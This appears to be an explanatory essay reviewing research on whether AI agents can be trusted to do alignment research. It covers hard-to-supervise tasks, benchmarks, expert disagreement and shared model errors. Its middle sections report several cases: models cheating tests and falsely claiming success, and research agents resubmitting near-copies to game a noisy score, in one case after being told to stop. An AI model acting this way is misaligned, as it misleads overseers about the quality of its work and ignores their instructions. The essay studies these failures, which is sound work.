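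*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, while a fuzzy task does not. People may still judge a fuzzy task well. Few people could define a bus in terms of pixels, but almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically flawed, because collecting more opinions does not remove systematic errors.

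### When AI systems research AI safety

Bowkis and colleagues discuss alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. One plan is for each generation of AI agents to do much of the research needed to make the next generation safe. People, or eventually the agents themselves, would combine the results into an estimate of how likely the next system is to be scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective.

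They argue that this estimate could be dangerously wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming. Researchers cannot safely test a powerful system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the real system. An agent trained on flawed human judgements of such work will make mistakes that its reviewers are unlikely to notice. Later experiments would expose these mistakes in most sciences, but here the first sign of one might be a dangerous system already in use.

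Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research also contains undetected errors. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. They abandoned the idea only after the Michelson-Morley experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. The argument therefore depends on whether AI agents' mistakes would be harder to find than people's. The paper gives several reasons to expect this, but it does not measure how many undetected errors each kind of research contains.

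### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Training on reviewers' verdicts removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent's papers contain ten errors of calculation and ten of interpretation, and reviewers catch 80% of the calculation errors but only 10% of the interpretation errors. They find 9 errors and miss 11. If training removes each type of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, 2 calculation errors and 9 interpretation errors remain. Reviewers of the new papers will find 2.5 errors on average and miss 8.5. The work will look much better to them because they find 72% fewer errors, but the number they miss has fallen by only 23%.

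The agent's work improved in this example, and human researchers also learn what reviewers object to. The premise is much more worrying if training creates new errors of the kind reviewers miss. This can happen, at least on a small scale. In Wen, Zhong and colleagues' programming experiment, evaluators accepted a larger share of the wrong programs after the model's training than before.

Bowkis and colleagues also cite evidence that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models misreport their work, but they don't measure how many errors go unnoticed, because people caught every case counted.

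*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a case in which a reviewer missed cheating. Researchers at Arcadia Impact gave teams of four to six Claude agents a research task and a score to improve. Each run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. After one run, a researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had done valuable work. But when the researchers questioned the agents partway through their work, one said it was submitting near-copies in the hope of a lucky score. The cheating did not spoil the overall result, but the case shows how easily a reviewer can miss something in so much material.

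### Unfamiliar mistakes and arguments that people cannot follow

AI agents may also make mistakes that a human colleague is unlikely to make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

However, an unfamiliar mistake can be easy to find once somebody knows to look for it, so the danger lies in those that nobody has discovered yet. For example, some language models change their estimate of which of two research proposals is better by up to 25 percentage points when the proposals swap places. Few people would expect this of a human expert, but anyone can detect it by asking again with the order reversed.

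People may be unable to evaluate some arguments, because the arguments rely on concepts that people lack or on patterns in more data than anyone could read. This premise concerns future systems, and there is little evidence for or against it. In mathematics, a proof checker can verify an argument that people find hard to follow, but no such checker exists for informal safety arguments.

A milder version of the problem already exists. The Arcadia Impact researchers found that their agents' descriptions of their own work always drifted into jargon that was very hard to understand. Supervisors can reject work they cannot follow, which gives agents a reason to explain their work but would also rule out any correct solution that has no simple explanation.

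### Mistakes that AI systems share

Copies of one model have the same training, so they may make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new system is safe but all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave.

Suppose papers of this kind report that a system is safe for every safe system and for 30% of unsafe ones. If a system initially has an even chance of being unsafe and the papers err independently, ten favourable papers reduce that chance to about 1 in 170,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the theory the papers share is false, and that if it is, all ten would report that the system is safe whether or not it is. The chance that the system is unsafe is then about 1 in 21, and a thousand more papers based on the same theory would hardly change it.

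Arcadia Impact's reruns suggest that agents repeat the same choices across runs. In one task, Claude agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions, and an AI judge scored the drafts. The agents noticed that the same text could score 5.75 or 3.0, so they kept resubmitting it, even after the researchers told them to stop. In a second run with a different Claude model, the agents also kept resubmitting text. Both runs used the same unusual piece of evidence, the share of a software testing tool's changes that Claude had written.

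This is limited evidence, because both models came from the same company. The researchers also suspect that telling the agents what conclusion to argue for encouraged the bad behaviour. Models from different companies might make different mistakes, although they learn from much of the same text. People can share mistaken assumptions too, as physicists did when they believed in the aether.

Adding reviewers does not help if they all accept a mistaken view of the problem. A reader commenting on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of aircraft in the 1980s and 1990s that flew into the ground while the autopilot followed its specification exactly. According to the reader, it took researchers from outside engineering to point out that the specification left out how pilots misunderstand automation.

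### Ten failures that could be measured

AI agents can do very good safety research when they have a reliable score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and inventing claims a source does not support. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and reading each other's results.

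Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The score for a benchmark was the share of the gap between the original model and perfect performance that the method closed. The researchers combined these scores using the geometric mean, which rewards methods that improve every benchmark. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but 5% on a third would score 32%, whereas its ordinary average would be 55%.

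The agents reduced all ten faults. The best-scoring method for each fault also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and supplied 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for each of these faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

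Chen and colleagues stress that the contest was uneven. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' advantage was largely that they could try many methods and find out which ones worked. This advantage is real, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher about $150, but it exists only where something can score the attempts.

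The study also suggests that agents could share mistakes, because they often chose the same kind of method. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% trained it on comparisons between answers. The agents abandoned the usual approach to two other faults when a different one scored better, but without scores they would not have had that reason to switch.

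Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly resubmissions of an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research and also confirmed the suspected cases, so the 2.4% excludes any cheating it failed to recognise.

Many safety questions have no score of this kind. One example, from *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), is whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. People also have to decide which scores are worth improving, and there is no benchmark for a failure nobody has thought of.

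### Experts who disagree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which research proposals experts prefer, a judgement with no objective score. Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The table shows how often two researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal out of two on the same topic.

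| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels together | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not help, but researchers who were still confident afterwards agreed with outsiders more often than the 50% expected by chance. These confident judgements made up less than a fifth of the total.

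In 17% of the disputes, one person had misread the proposal. The researchers had also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. But more reading time would not necessarily settle the 23% of disputes in which they had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, or the 21% in which they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

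For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had rated one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most others were close to chance.

The gap is probably real, since the uncertainty for each model is about 10 points either way, but the people and the models did not work under the same conditions. A reader of *TASTE* pointed out on the forum LessWrong that the people had talked to each other before giving their final ratings, while the models had not. A member of the research team agreed that a fairer conclusion would compare models with pairs of researchers after discussion.

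Some of the models' errors were systematic. Fable 5 correctly judged 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions, which implies that it correctly judged only about a quarter of the other 18. Models focused on how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

Imperfect labels limit the test. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and two equally accurate experts make independent errors and agree 77% of the time. Each expert is then right about 87% of the time, so a judge who was always right would score only 87% against either expert's labels. A model that scored 60% would be right about 64% of the time. If the experts share a mistake, a model that repeats it will outscore one that avoids it.

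Experts' judgement therefore still has value, but their imperfect agreement makes it a poor standard for recognising a model that is better than they are. SoundnessBench (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can judge the soundness of 1,099 real research proposals, has the same limit because its labels come from reviewers' opinions.

### Training on tasks that people can check

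Supervisors can train a system on tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. For instance, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it can later design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Bowkis and colleagues warn that this teaches the right skill only if the existing tests measure honesty.

The evidence suggests that models' skills carry over unevenly from one kind of task to another. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models at general agent tasks but scored near chance on TASTE. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

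Supervisors can measure how well a skill carries over to new problems by testing the model on research projects that finished after its training data ended, since people know the results and the model does not. They can also use questions that experts can answer but the supervisors cannot. Both methods take a lot of expert time and need known answers, so somebody still has to judge whether success on these tests means success on questions with no known answer.

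### Waiting for outcomes

Sometimes the missing check becomes available later. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on literature up to 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals shared many tasks and methods with the published papers but rarely the same concrete plans. In blind comparisons by experts, the AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest short in expected success. But what researchers publish within a year shows what they chose to pursue, and the value of that work may take much longer to become clear.

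Waiting takes time, and it is safe only if people can recover from the mistakes they are waiting to discover. The parcel robot can recover from a few falls while it learns about the ice, but a developer who releases a dangerous system to find out whether a safety argument was right may not get a second try. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Experiments on these failures would be slow, so safety research could fall behind research that makes systems more capable.

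### Withholding reliance

A supervisor who cannot tell whether an answer is right can refuse to act on it. Suppose relying on a sound safety argument gains 1 unit and relying on an unsound one loses 99. Relying on the argument is then worthwhile only if it is more than 99% likely to be sound. Suppose also that the argument starts with a 50% chance of being sound, and that three experts who are each right 87% of the time all approve it. If they err independently, their approval raises the probability to 99.7%, which is enough to rely on the argument, but if they all have the same blind spot, the probability could be only 87%.

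Refusing AI help with alignment research also has drawbacks. The philosopher Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that making very powerful AI safe may take a huge amount of difficult work, possibly very quickly, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. AI agents could also test and improve the methods people use to evaluate AI research, so refusing all their help would delay the tools that might make that help trustworthy.

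Supervisors can use AI research to find dangers while refusing to accept its assurances of safety. If an AI agent reports that a system behaves dangerously in a certain situation, people can recreate the situation and see for themselves, but they have no comparable way to check a report that the system is safe in every situation. Under this policy, the research can give supervisors reasons to stop a release but can never justify one by itself.
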